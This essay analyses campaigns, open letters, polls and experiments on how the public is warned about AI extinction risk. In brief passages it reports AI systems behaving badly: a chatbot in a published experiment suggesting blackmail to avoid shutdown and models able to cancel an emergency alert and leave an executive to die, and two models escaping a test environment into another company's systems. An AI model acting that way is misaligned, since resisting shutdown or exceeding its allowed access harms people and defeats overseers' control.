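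As the title of Nolan's *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and ‘AI godfathers’ call on AI* (2025) suggests, the people who signed had little else in common. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* called them the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety. They also gave different reasons. The institute's press release, reposted in March 2026 as Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026), quotes Russell as saying that AI developers themselves acknowledge a significant chance of extinction. In the same release, Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, writes about human rights and dignity, and the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt complains about companies that "groom our kids" and feed people junk. A statement about extinction alone would have fit Russell's reasons much better than Gordon-Levitt's.

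Max Tegmark, the physicist who heads the institute, explained part of the thinking in *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* (2025). He divides people who worry about AI into those who want their own company or country to build superintelligence first, as safely as possible, and those who think nobody should race to build it. People in both groups had signed the 2023 statement, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Tegmark wanted the public to see the difference between the groups, and a call for a ban showed it. He says he invited the chief executives of all the leading American AI companies to sign the call, and none did.

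Tegmark also defends the lack of precise definitions. He thinks experts and legislators should work out the wording of a law after there is political will for a ban. He gives the example of child labour, which people were right to oppose before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". He doesn't say why extinction comes last among the harms. The word "even" suggests that the list runs from the more familiar harms to the most extreme, an order less likely to put readers off at the start.

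Even the qualifications in such a text can put people off. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, objected to the statement but said he would have stayed silent if it had simply said that nobody should ever build superintelligence. He was bothered by the condition that safety be proven first, because he couldn't see how existing research would continue under it. This surprised Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who had signed, because he had assumed the condition was there to win over people like Ball. Mowshowitz, who reports the exchange, doubts that Ball would have stayed silent.

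Other supporters wanted stronger wording. Soares signed although he would have written a different statement. A reader of Mowshowitz's article wanted a ban on artificial general intelligence (AI roughly as capable as people), arguing that more hardware would soon turn it into superintelligence. Another reader agreed with the aim but thought too few people would sign a statement calling for it.

### Keeping humans in charge

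By 2026, the institute was working with groups that had little interest in superintelligence. *“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition* (Hardin, 2026) describes how faith groups, labour unions, conservative broadcasters and progressive campaigners wrote the declaration in a series of workshops and then met in New Orleans to ratify it. The declaration has five headings, beginning with "Keeping Humans in Charge", and its first principle is that humanity must remain in control.

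The declaration doesn't mention extinction, but some of its principles address dangers that researchers associate with it. These principles include an off switch for powerful systems and a ban on systems that replicate themselves or resist shutdown. Another principle describes disempowerment without using the word, opposing anything that would "irreversibly limit our agency over our future". The declaration also includes rules on labelling AI-generated content and on chatbots that exploit children.

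Anthony Aguirre, the institute's chief executive, presented the declaration as a guide for "ordinary Americans who are fighting for a human future". In his account, they are fighting a "race to replace" people, a phrase Tegmark also used, according to Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026). The phrase covers both a screenwriter losing her job and human extinction. The organizers gave no reason for omitting extinction. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* observes that the new allies don't necessarily share the most extreme fears of people who work on AI safety, which probably explains the omission.

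The Future of Life Institute also had polling to show that the principles were popular, but it doesn't seem to have used polling to choose the main ones. According to its copy of the declaration, the New Orleans meeting took place on 26–28 January 2026. The survey in its *New Poll* (2026) took place more than three weeks later, on 19–20 February. The coalition finalized the text after the meeting, so the results could still have influenced details. On 9 February, before the survey, the institute had launched Protect What's Human, an advertising campaign for AI safety rules that ran in five states with a budget of up to $8 million.

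### What a signature tells people

The organizers of all these texts except the book had to weigh how many people would sign against how much a signature would mean. If, for example, 90% of potential signers accept any given claim and they judge each claim independently, then 90% could sign a text with one claim, about 59% a text with five, and only about 3% a text with 33.

A list of harms has the opposite effect if people need only one of them as a reason to sign. If 30% of people worry enough about lost jobs to support a ban, 30% about lost freedom and 30% about extinction, and these worries are again independent, then about 66% have at least one reason to support it. In reality, people with one of these worries tend to have the others, so both effects are smaller than these figures imply. But the second effect helps explain why the 2025 statement could combine a long list of harms with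 a single demand and attract a wide range of people.

People also sign texts that they only partly agree with. The Future of Life Institute said that not all signatories of the pause letter agreed with it "a hundred percent" and that this was fine. The technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the largest American federation of unions, endorsed the "spirit" of the 2026 declaration's principles and added its own statement about workers' rights. It also warned against treating the adoption of AI as inevitable. More than 900 people, including DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman, and 313 organizations have signed the declaration. Because it contains so many principles, an outsider can't tell which ones persuaded a particular person to sign.

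Even the 2023 statement, which made a single claim, was read in different ways. Bruce Schneier, a prominent computer security expert, signed it, but two days after its release he wrote in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* that he didn't think AI posed a risk of human extinction at all. He had read the sentence as a comparison, and thought AI belonged with pandemics and nuclear weapons as a risk to take seriously without panicking. The headlines about extinction surprised him. He concluded that he should have paid attention to the word "extinction" and should stop signing group statements.

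The statement's grammar helps explain Schneier's reading. Someone who says "Fixing the leak in the roof should be a priority" assumes there is a leak and argues only about priorities. The 2023 statement likewise assumes a risk of extinction and calls for making it a priority alongside other global problems. Someone who agreed about the priority could easily overlook the assumption. The sentence "AI could cause human extinction" would have prevented this, but Schneier presumably wouldn't have signed it, and nobody knows how many others would have refused.

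Brevity may also have suited signatories who didn't want to commit to anything. Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers* (2023) suggests that the lack of detail attracted the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, Altman and Dario Amodei, because it played up the power of their technology without limiting what they could do later. This is plausible, but Altman did support some concrete proposals at the time. He had just called for regulation before the US Senate, and Roose reports that he supported licences for the makers of the largest models. The statement didn't show whether a signatory wanted licences, a halt or more research.

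The 2025 statement has the reverse weakness. It says much more about policy, and the chief executives didn't sign it, which told people something about where they stood. But it says less about the danger, because a person can want the ban without believing that AI could kill anyone. Newspapers couldn't honestly report it as a warning of extinction from hundreds of experts, as they could with the 2023 statement, to which Schneier was an awkward exception.

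### Creators and their titles

Campaigners have also started paying people who already have an audience. In Berkeley in 2026, the Frame Fellowship supported about a dozen experienced content creators for eight weeks, on condition that 60% of their content be about AI's impact on society. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that this content could cover workplace automation as well as catastrophe. One fellow, Janet Oganah, mostly discusses AI through work and jobs, for an audience that is about 70% women and includes many people in the African diaspora. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 media projects since 2025 and planned to spend $100,000 a month on them.

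At the event that closed the fellowship, Jeffrey Ladish, who runs the nonprofit Palisade Research, said that terms such as "recursive self-improvement" mean nothing to most people. He had learned to talk about the subject by telling strangers in bars and airports that he was an AI researcher and adding, "I think we might all die." He said they usually wanted to hear more, though people who chat to a stranger in a bar are not a representative sample of the public. His approach is close to MIRI's.

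Campaigners such as ControlAI pay other creators because this can reach far more people than their own channels do. The videos on ControlAI's YouTube channel received just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026. One paid collaboration with another creator received 1.6 million, and an episode of the science series SciShow that ControlAI sponsored received 1.8 million. Most of that difference probably comes from the creators' existing audiences, so it is weak evidence of which message works. View counts also don't measure whether viewers came away more worried. Hank Green, who made the SciShow episode, says he leans toward thinking it "silly" that AI would kill everyone.

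One of the videos ControlAI made with creators is titled "This 17-Second Trick Could Stop AI From Killing You". The title describes a threat to the individual viewer, who can apparently avert it in 17 seconds. A video title has to win clicks against dozens of others on the same screen. People can watch the video without agreeing with its title, whereas signing a statement implies agreement.

Drew Spartz, whose YouTube channel Species has more than 300,000 subscribers, told the audience in Berkeley about a video that had initially flopped. It covered an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested it could use blackmail to avoid being shut down. Spartz found another detail in the research paper, probably a contrived scenario in which models could cancel an emergency alert and leave an executive to die. He replaced "blackmail" in the video's title with "murder", and the video went on to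 reach 10 million views. MIRI's strategy had ruled out making its own frightening demonstrations, partly because MIRI thought the most worrying abilities would not show up in one until it was too late, but Spartz could use one that an AI company had already published.

Spartz's story suggests that a more violent word draws more viewers, but it isn't a controlled test. The video had one title first and the other later, so anything else that changed in between could have contributed. YouTube might have begun recommending it more widely, or the experiment might have been in the news. He changed the title because the video was doing badly, and some videos that start badly recover anyway. The report also doesn't include the number of views before the change. And creators who speak at an event about reaching large audiences are more likely to mention the title change that worked than several that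 didn't.

A proper test would show each title to randomly chosen viewers during the same period and compare how many clicked. It would measure only which word attracts more attention. Both words describe an AI harming particular people, so the comparison can't show whether extinction or loss of control makes the more effective warning. Researchers would also have to ask viewers what they believed afterwards, including any who clicked on "murder" because they found it ridiculous.

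## How the public received the warnings

The warning that drew the largest response in 2026 came from Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who announced on X on Tuesday 8 September that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, working on pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from a huge body of text. He accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives" (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*).

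Coxon said the companies' safety work was too weak for the pressure it was under, though he didn't call it a sham. He thought it was weak because researchers who could see the hazards kept working, believing a competitor would move faster if they stopped. He also said private companies shouldn't be making this decision alone. That objection is about who chooses humanity's future, and it would apply even if the technology turned out to be fairly safe.

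Evan Hubinger replied to Coxon the next day, estimating a more than 10% chance that AI kills everyone within a decade. "Jacob is correct here," he wrote, adding that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to get one. He was kinder to the company than Coxon, saying he believed it was trying its best. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, reports that two more of Anthropic's safety researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, backed Coxon's account, and that Benton called it "broadly accurate".

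### Politicians and company heads

Members of Congress responded within a day or so. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* quotes Democratic Senator Chris Murphy on a "blind race to build a death machine first". Democratic Representative Ted Lieu renewed his push for an AI kill switch, and Senator Bernie Sanders called his colleagues to a briefing on AI's "extraordinary dangers". Republican Senator Ted Cruz, better known for wanting the US to outpace China on AI, spoke of "dangerous and frightening" risks and accepted the need for guardrails. In Britain, a former Treasury minister proposed a multinational treaty on superintelligence.

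According to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced their bill to ban superintelligence on 3 September, five days before Coxon resigned. The same blog reports that when a reporter asked President Trump on 11 September whether he had concerns about extinction, he answered, "No, I don't have any." His concern was that the United States might fail to win at AI. Two days later he blamed "very negative forces" for the warnings, and soon afterwards he was calling the fear of extinction a hoax.

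On 12 September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", which argued for deliberately slowing how fast AI gains new abilities. Sam Altman said OpenAI would match Anthropic's first commitment, Elon Musk posted "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct. Amodei, Altman and Hassabis had already acknowledged the danger by signing the one-sentence statement on extinction in 2023, but their public support for slowing down was new.

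### Why this warning spread

Coxon's post passed 100 million views within days, and Axios put the figure at 142 million on X alone. When Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, his post gave a very similar message, that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma, who led the study of how Claude can undermine its users' autonomy, left Anthropic in February 2026 warning that "the world is in peril". His warning drew about 1 million views in 48 hours.

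One person who sees a post three times can count as three views, so Lichtenberg overstates the audience when he writes of "over 100 million accounts". Views also don't measure agreement. Still, the gaps of sixteen to one over Leike and a hundred to one over Sharma are too large to be explained by how views are counted.

Neither Coxon's standing nor the number of people behind his warning explains the political response to it. Axios calls him a low-level employee who had been at Anthropic for four months, whereas Geoffrey Hinton was among the most respected scientists in the field when he left Google in 2023 to speak freely. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founders of Anthropic, asked the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. Lichtenberg counts their letter among the earlier warnings that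 produced no comparable political response.

Hubinger's confirmation set this episode apart. A company can portray someone who quits as disgruntled, but it can hardly do the same with the person who runs its alignment research and plans to stay. Hubinger also gave journalists a number, a deadline and an unambiguous outcome, none of which were in Coxon's phrase about gambling. But his reply can't explain the attention the post got on its first day, and other people had given numbers before, including Hinton, whose 10–20% estimate was years old by then.

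Events had also made the warning easier to believe. In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped from their closed test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Axios describes Washington as "already rattled" by this when Coxon resigned. Nobody was hurt, but politicians now had a real example of AI systems going where their makers had not meant them to go, and no longer had to cite fiction such as Skynet. The incident cannot have been enough by itself to make people believe the warning, because the employees' letter also came after it.

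Lichtenberg gives most weight to data centres, the warehouses of computers that AI runs on. Data centres weren't a political issue when Hinton resigned. In three separate trackers of American opinion, an even three-way split became majority opposition in February and March 2026, so Sharma's warning came just as the mood was changing. By September, 64% of people in a Reuters/Ipsos survey said that building data centres rapidly was not a good thing, and 77% were worried about electricity prices. In two other polls, at least 71% opposed a local data centre, more than opposed a nuclear plant. The governors of Texas and Pennsylvania, a Republican and a Democrat who had both welcomed the industry, moved to pause or restrict it.

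This explains why so many people were ready to think badly of AI companies. It explains less well why a claim about extinction caught on, since higher electricity bills are not evidence of that risk. But Coxon had accused the companies of recklessness, and people who already thought they were reckless with the local water supply could easily have accepted that accusation.

Lichtenberg's remaining explanation is the "availability cascade", a term that Timur Kuran, an economist, and Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar, use for a belief that gains plausibility from repetition. People who hear a fear find it more believable and repeat it to others, so the belief can spread even if the evidence stays the same.

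A simple example shows how little evidence may lie behind widespread agreement. Suppose a danger is as likely as not to be real, and people decide in turn whether to believe in it, each with a private hunch that is right two times in three. The first two people say it is real. A third, whose own hunch is that it isn't, has two hunches against one and sensibly goes along with them. Everyone after that is in the same position, so a million people may end up agreeing because of two hunches. There is a one in five chance that those two hunches were both wrong, however many people later agree.

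A true warning can spread in this way as easily as a false one, so the size of Coxon's audience is no evidence that he is wrong, or that he is more right than Leike or Sharma. Agreement from Marks and Benton is stronger evidence than a stranger's repost because they could see for themselves what was going on inside Anthropic. But the three are colleagues who talk to each other, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent witnesses.

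These explanations can all be true. An audience that already distrusts an industry will repeat a warning about it more readily, and a reply from a senior colleague gives people another reason to repeat it. Nobody can tell from a single event how much each contributed.

### What the polls asked

The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) describes a Politico poll taken almost immediately after the warnings. The London firm Public First questioned 2,064 US adults online on 13–15 September, with a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points. Asked about the risk that advanced AI destroys humanity, 17% called it "almost certain", 20% "significant" and 26% "moderate", so 63% saw at least a moderate risk. About half thought AI leaders who give such warnings sincerely believe them, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing.

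Headlines made these answers sound stronger than they were. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) presents a judgement about risk as a feeling, though someone who ticks "moderate" may not be frightened at all. Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026) goes further, but the article also reports that 22% saw a very small risk or none. Reports of the poll also differ on whether AI "could" or "will" destroy humanity, and a person might be almost certain that it could and still doubt that it will.

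Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, found a larger majority with a more weakly worded question. It reported that 73% of American adults were concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival", with 38% very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned. Because the wording includes both "could" and "potentially", anyone who sees even a small chance of disaster has grounds to express concern.

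The same poll found that 52% of people were more worried about humans using AI to harm humanity, against 33% who were more worried about autonomous AI agents, even in the month when the news was full of warnings that AI might kill everyone. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published on 18 September, found that most Americans worried AI models would act on their own to harm people. The two results are compatible, because someone can have both worries and rank one above the other.

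The table sets these results beside some older ones, roughly from the largest figure to the smallest.

| Question | Date | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are you concerned that future AI could threaten human survival? | September 2026 | US adults | 73% concerned, 38% "very" |
| How great is the risk that advanced AI destroys humanity? | September 2026 | 2,064 US adults | 63% at least "moderate", 37% at least "significant" |
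| How likely is it that AI will destroy humanity? | October 2025 | 1,770 US adults | 53% at least "somewhat likely" |
| Are you concerned that AI will end the human race? | June 2025 | 1,112 US adult citizens | 43% concerned, 16% "very" |
| Is it likely that humanity will go extinct because of AI? | May–June 2026 | 3,008 registered US voters | 27% likely |
| Which listed causes of human extinction are likeliest? | 2023 | British public | 17% chose AI or robots |
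| Name three likely causes of human extinction within 100 years | July–August 2024 | 1,452 British adults | 9% named AI |

The samples and dates differ, so wording can't account for every gap. It probably accounts for much of the drop from 53% to 27%, because those two polls of Americans were only about eight months apart and worry about AI wasn't falling in between. People can read "destroy humanity" as the ruin of civilization, a reading that "go extinct" doesn't allow.

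Poll questions that use "concerned", "at risk" and "likely" also measure different things. A parent can be very concerned about an operation that goes wrong one time in a hundred. If Hubinger's estimate is only a little above 10%, he could truthfully tell Quinnipiac that he was very concerned and Politico that the risk was significant, but he would have to tell the third pollster that AI was unlikely to destroy humanity in the coming decade. A reader who saw only that last answer might think he was a sceptic.

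The two British figures at the bottom of the table show that fewer people named AI when nobody suggested it to them. Rethink Priorities, a research organization, asked people to "please list three things that you think would be most likely" to cause human extinction in the next 100 years, and they typed their own answers. Of these people, 58% named climate change, 42% nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction, 37% pandemics and 25% cosmic events such as asteroids. AI was named by 9%, just behind natural disasters. When YouGov had shown Britons a list of causes in 2023, 17% had picked AI.

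AI's figure fell by nearly half when people typed their own answers instead of choosing from a list, even though most of those who typed gave three answers and those with a list picked about two. Climate change rose from 38% with the list to 58% without it. Rethink Priorities suggests two possible explanations. People may not think of AI as a cause of extinction until someone mentions it, and then find it plausible. Or they may think of it but not say so for fear of looking silly, a fear that seeing AI on a list would remove. The survey was done two years before Coxon's resignation, and both obstacles have surely shrunk since.

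Results also differ when surveys ask for a numerical estimate. In an earlier American survey by Rethink Priorities, the most common estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction by 2100 was about 1%, but the median was around 15%. A campaigner could cite the median and a sceptic the most common answer, both from the same survey.

Naming a cause seems to raise concern. In April 2023 YouGov asked 1,000 American citizens how concerned they were about the end of the human race from any cause, and 43% were at least somewhat concerned. Later in the survey, 46% were at least somewhat concerned about AI alone causing it. AI Impacts had found the same inconsistency among researchers, who gave higher estimates when the question named loss of control as the cause. In the YouGov survey, more people were concerned about nuclear weapons (66%), world war (66%), a pandemic (53%) and climate change (52%)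 than about AI, which ranked fifth of nine causes, ahead of asteroids and alien invasion.

### Stopping or slowing

The answer options matter at least as much when pollsters ask what should be done. Politico asked respondents to choose between saying that AI was "good enough" and development should pause, and saying that it should continue for the sake of its benefits. The pause won 48% and continuing won 31%. Quinnipiac offered four options, including a middle course, and 47% said American companies should slow down, while only 30% said they should stop building powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. The CBS News poll also found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it.

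A year earlier, the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for a halt, had found that just under two-thirds of respondents supported an immediate pause until developers could prove that advanced AI was safe. People can support a pause when a pollster proposes one and still prefer a slowdown when that is also an option. Polls find support for slower development whatever the wording. Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reports that 64% held that view in an October AP-NORC poll. Quinnipiac found that 86% favoured making companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development somewhat.

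Adding arguments to a poll question changed people's answers only slightly. In April 2023, YouGov randomly gave people one of three versions of a question about the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute's letter had called for. Support was 57% with no arguments, 61% with the letter's warning of "profound risks to society and humanity", and 60% with that warning followed by the critics' reply.

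### Change over three years

YouGov has repeatedly asked Americans how concerned they are that AI might "cause the end of the human race on Earth". In April 2023, soon after the pause letter, 46% of 20,810 American adults were very or somewhat concerned. That share fell to 43% in November (YouGov, 2023) and 36% by the end of 2024, according to MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*. It then rose from 37% in March 2025 to 43% in June (YouGov, 2025). Over more than two years in which AI improved enormously, concern about extinction fell and then recovered nearly to its starting level.

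Concern has recently risen among liberals but not among conservatives. In YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, published in September 2026, 61% of liberals were concerned, up from 42% in 2023, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. Conservatives were slightly more likely than liberals to be concerned in 2023, but liberals are now more likely to be, by 17 points.

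Other measures put the partisan gap anywhere from small to very large. In the Politico poll, 70% of people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and 60% of Trump's voters saw at least a moderate risk, and the two groups were equally likely to call destruction almost certain. But YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats and only 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI "very serious" in a poll on 18–21 September. That question covers every kind of risk, and a Republican who is not worried about biased software or lost jobs may still take extinction seriously.

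The partisan divide predates Trump's remarks in September, though they may have widened it. Early in 2026, YouGov found that 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race. These figures could reflect conservatives following a president who wants to win the race with China, or equally liberals reacting against an industry they associate with him.

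It is unclear whether the September warnings changed people's minds. SmarterArticles says belief "rose on cue", from 53% in October 2025 to 63% in the Politico poll, but the difference could be due entirely to wording, since the 53% thought destruction likely and the 63% saw at least a moderate risk. Quinnipiac's polls allow a better comparison because they have asked more than once whether AI will do more harm than good in people's daily lives. In March, 55% said it would, according to Bloomberg Law's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). At the end of September, after the most heavily publicized warnings yet, 53% did. This suggests the warnings did not change people's view of everyday AI, though they could have changed what people expect in the long run.

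### Losing control and losing freedom

Few polls cover extinction and loss of control separately, but in those that do, more people expect loss of control. In an October 2025 Yahoo survey by YouGov, 63% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would become "so intellectually advanced that humans won't be able to control it anymore", and 53% that it would destroy humanity, according to Android Central. At least 10% must therefore have expected humans to lose control without being destroyed. Optimism was about as common, with 60% saying AI would probably help with problems such as curing cancer and stopping climate change, so at least 13% expected it both to do that and to destroy humanity.

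More people worry about becoming dependent on technology, the everyday form of gradually handing control to AI, than about extinction. In YouGov's June 2025 survey, half of Americans were "very concerned" that AI would make people more dependent on technology and 49% that it would diminish human creativity and drive, while only 16% were very concerned about the end of the human race. Years earlier, slightly more Britons worried about over-reliance on machines than about an uprising. Surveillance and privacy also worry more people than extinction does. In YouGov's early 2026 survey, 76% were concerned about technology's effect on government surveillance and 83% about its effect on personal privacy, compared with 41% who were concerned that a technology would end the human race.

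Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026) reports similar results. In its August survey, fewer than 6% objected to requiring schools to disclose when AI evaluates students, and 59% wanted strict regulation because of the technology's risks. Half described themselves as worried. Worry was almost as common among people who use AI every day (48%), so unfamiliarity doesn't explain it. Anger had grown faster than worry, from 19% in late 2024 to 30%.

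These questions still don't cover permanent disempowerment. Being unable to control a machine, relying on one too much and having the government read one's messages are separate complaints, and none of the polls asked how people would feel about a comfortable life in which humanity no longer decided anything.

Suffering hardly appears in the public response. Clearer Thinking, a website on psychology and decision-making, had people in the United States rate 16 concerns about AI individually. The data date from October 2025, according to Travis M.'s longer report of the study. Political alignment made no significant difference to overall concern. People worried least about the possible suffering of AI systems, which scored clearly below the other fifteen concerns. The low score is for machines that might feel, so it doesn't show how people would rate a future of human misery.

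### Why agreement doesn't make AI a priority

The magazine The Argument surveyed 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026 (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). It found that 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of those surveyed thought extinction was likely and did not put AI among their top two issues.

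If 27% of voters expect extinction and 25% expect it without ranking AI as a leading issue, only about 2% both expect extinction and rank AI. That is about 7% of those who expect extinction. Among the 73% who don't expect it, between 5% and 6% rank AI (4% of all voters). Rounding alone could explain the gap between the two groups. Believing that AI will probably end humanity apparently made people hardly any more likely to treat it as a leading issue, and most of those who did treat it as one had other concerns.

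Salience is a demanding test, because a voter who can name only two issues may be thinking about the rent and a parent's medical bills, and would have to care more about AI than about one of those to name it. The title's "don't care" is unfair to such a voter. SmarterArticles relies on weaker evidence for the same gap. It cites a March 2026 Gallup survey in which health care led a list of 16 worries that didn't include AI, but people can't choose a worry that isn't on the list. It also cites a February march through London's King's Cross that drew about 300 people and was, according to its organizers, the largest AI safety protest up to then. The survey and the march both took place months before Coxon resigned.

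Jain and his colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs think the danger stays theoretical for voters who don't see AI affecting their own lives. Other surveys support this. In the poll MarketingProfs reported, people thought AI was more likely to harm society and the economy than themselves, and 72% weren't worried about losing their jobs or hours to it. Axios says most people experience AI as a smarter search engine. In the Yahoo survey, 85% of those who had used a chatbot found it at least somewhat helpful, which may make it harder for them to see AI as a threat to humanity.

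Answers also depend on the time frame. In a 2023 YouGov poll about the end of the human race from any cause, 51% of respondents thought it at least somewhat likely within a thousand years, but only 18% thought so for the next ten. Someone who says extinction is likely without giving a date may be thinking of a time after their own death.

Some of the agreement may also be shallow. People who have never thought about AI and extinction will often give a pollster an opinion anyway, as the jump from 9% to 17% in Britain suggests. An opinion formed on the spot is unlikely to decide a vote. Many people also have mixed feelings. In a survey published in July by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026), about half of Americans disagreed that creating AI would be wrong whatever its benefits.

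It is hard for people to know what to do about the risk of extinction. In a 2019 British survey, most people already felt unable to influence how AI develops. Data centres are easier to oppose, because there is a site, a planning meeting and an official who can say no. Local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 data centre projects worth about $130 billion in the first three months of 2026. People will organize against AI when they have something nearby to oppose. The nearest equivalent for superintelligence is a government that could regulate it. Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026) reports that by October most voters wanted new rules and thought neither the administration nor Congress was taking the risks seriously enough.

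Jain expects opinion to move fast if the harm becomes real, and compares it to abortion in the United States. Polls had long shown that ending the constitutional right to abortion would be unpopular, but they gave little idea of how badly it would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court did it in 2022. The comparison fits mass unemployment better than extinction, because voters would live through unemployment and could punish politicians for it. For extinction, voters would have to react to a smaller disaster beforehand, and Yank-Jacobs worries that only a crisis will raise the issue's importance. A lesser shock may be enough for politicians, since the Hugging Face incident alarmed Washington without being a disaster for anyone. It is less clear whether it is enough for voters, because The Argument's poll came before both that incident and Coxon's resignation.

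## Experiments on which description of the risk persuades

Polls record what people think about AI, but they can't show what persuaded them. To test which messages persuade, researchers can give people different ones at random and compare their answers afterwards. The assignment is random because people who chose to read an article about extinction would probably have been worried already. Some researchers instead question the same people before and after a message, and others just ask people which message they prefer.

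### What warnings do to people's beliefs

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) describes three online experiments with 10,800 people. The researchers questioned 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June. One group read five headlines, with their opening lines, about existential risk. A second group read headlines about present harms, a third read headlines about the benefits of AI, and a control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the groups would read different content in a similar style.

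The existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 points in the third, roughly as if one reader in four had moved up by a point. On a ten-point version of the question, ratings rose by 0.31 points, but that could have been chance after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. The correction was needed because they had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. If all 69 were false and each test had a 5% chance of a false alarm, three or four would still look true.

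Concern about present harms didn't consistently fall. In the first experiment, people who read the existential headlines also rated AI as 0.18 points more capable of causing present harms. In the second, they rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which just missed statistical significance after correction, but rated the harms as more likely. In the third and largest experiment, the differences in impact and likelihood were both close to zero.

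Respondents thought present harms were more likely than existential ones, whatever they had read. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Gilardi says they are "much more worried about present risks". That fits their judgements of likelihood, but they rated the impact of the two kinds of harm about equally. The ten-point scale may partly explain the similar impact ratings, since someone who gives mass unemployment a nine can rate human extinction only one point higher.

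These experiments measured beliefs immediately after people read a few headlines, so the effects might fade within days. The capability question, about how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" a problem, also mixes what AI could do with what it will do. Hoes and Gilardi noticed this and asked about likelihood and impact separately in the later experiments. Their existential narrative combines AI escaping human control with the catastrophe that follows, so the results can't show which part worried people.

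Longer texts can have larger effects. In an American experiment with about 3,000 people in May 2024, some read a mock news article of about 400 words on the dangers of AI, including surveillance, errors and students who no longer learn to write. Their expectations of AI's effects on jobs, health care and other parts of life were 0.80 points lower on a seven-point scale than those of people who read only a definition of AI. A matching article about benefits raised expectations by half as much. The article about dangers also increased support for federal regulation, but only by 0.21 points. An experiment three years earlier used a single sentence, which mentioned that AI "could spell the end of humanity". Support for developing AI was 55% among people who read it and 58% among people who read no message.

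Those two experiments differ in more than the length of the text. The longer article described many specific harms, and the researchers excluded anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on it. They therefore measured its effect only on people who spent at least that long on it, which most readers of a news site may not do.

In one part of *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026), 97 Americans read a "Doomsday" packet of excerpts from three published pieces on catastrophic risks and major harms from AI. Afterwards they viewed AI's effect on society much more negatively and had less confidence in safety testing. Hou and colleagues measured the strength of the evidence with a Bayes factor, which is how many times more probable the data are if people's views changed than if they didn't. It was about 147,000 for AI's effect on society and 37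 for safety testing.

The evidence was inconclusive on whether the reading changed people's views about humans losing control of AI, which is surprising after so much reading about catastrophe. The answers about control and testing are hard to interpret because Hou and colleagues asked different questions on those subjects before and after the reading, always in the same order, so a change could come partly from the questions. The result on AI's effect on society is more secure because they asked the same question both times. It is also the vaguest of the three, since a reader could decide that AI is bad for society without expecting it to kill people or take control of them.

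### Choosing the best message

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 messages about AI risk on 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025 to find out which would make people most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They tested three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk.

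They used best-worst choice, which market researchers call maximum difference scaling. Each person answered 15 questions. Every question showed four of the 18 messages, chosen at random, and the person picked the strongest and the weakest. One answer settles five of the six possible pairs, because the strongest message beats the other three and the two in the middle both beat the weakest. Only the order of the middle two remains unknown. Across the whole sample, each message appeared about 3,500 times. A simple score is

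score = (times chosen best − times chosen worst) / times shown

A message that people chose as best 1,200 times and as worst 500 times, out of 3,500, would score 0.2. Forcing people to choose is useful because many would give nearly every message four out of five if they rated each one separately.

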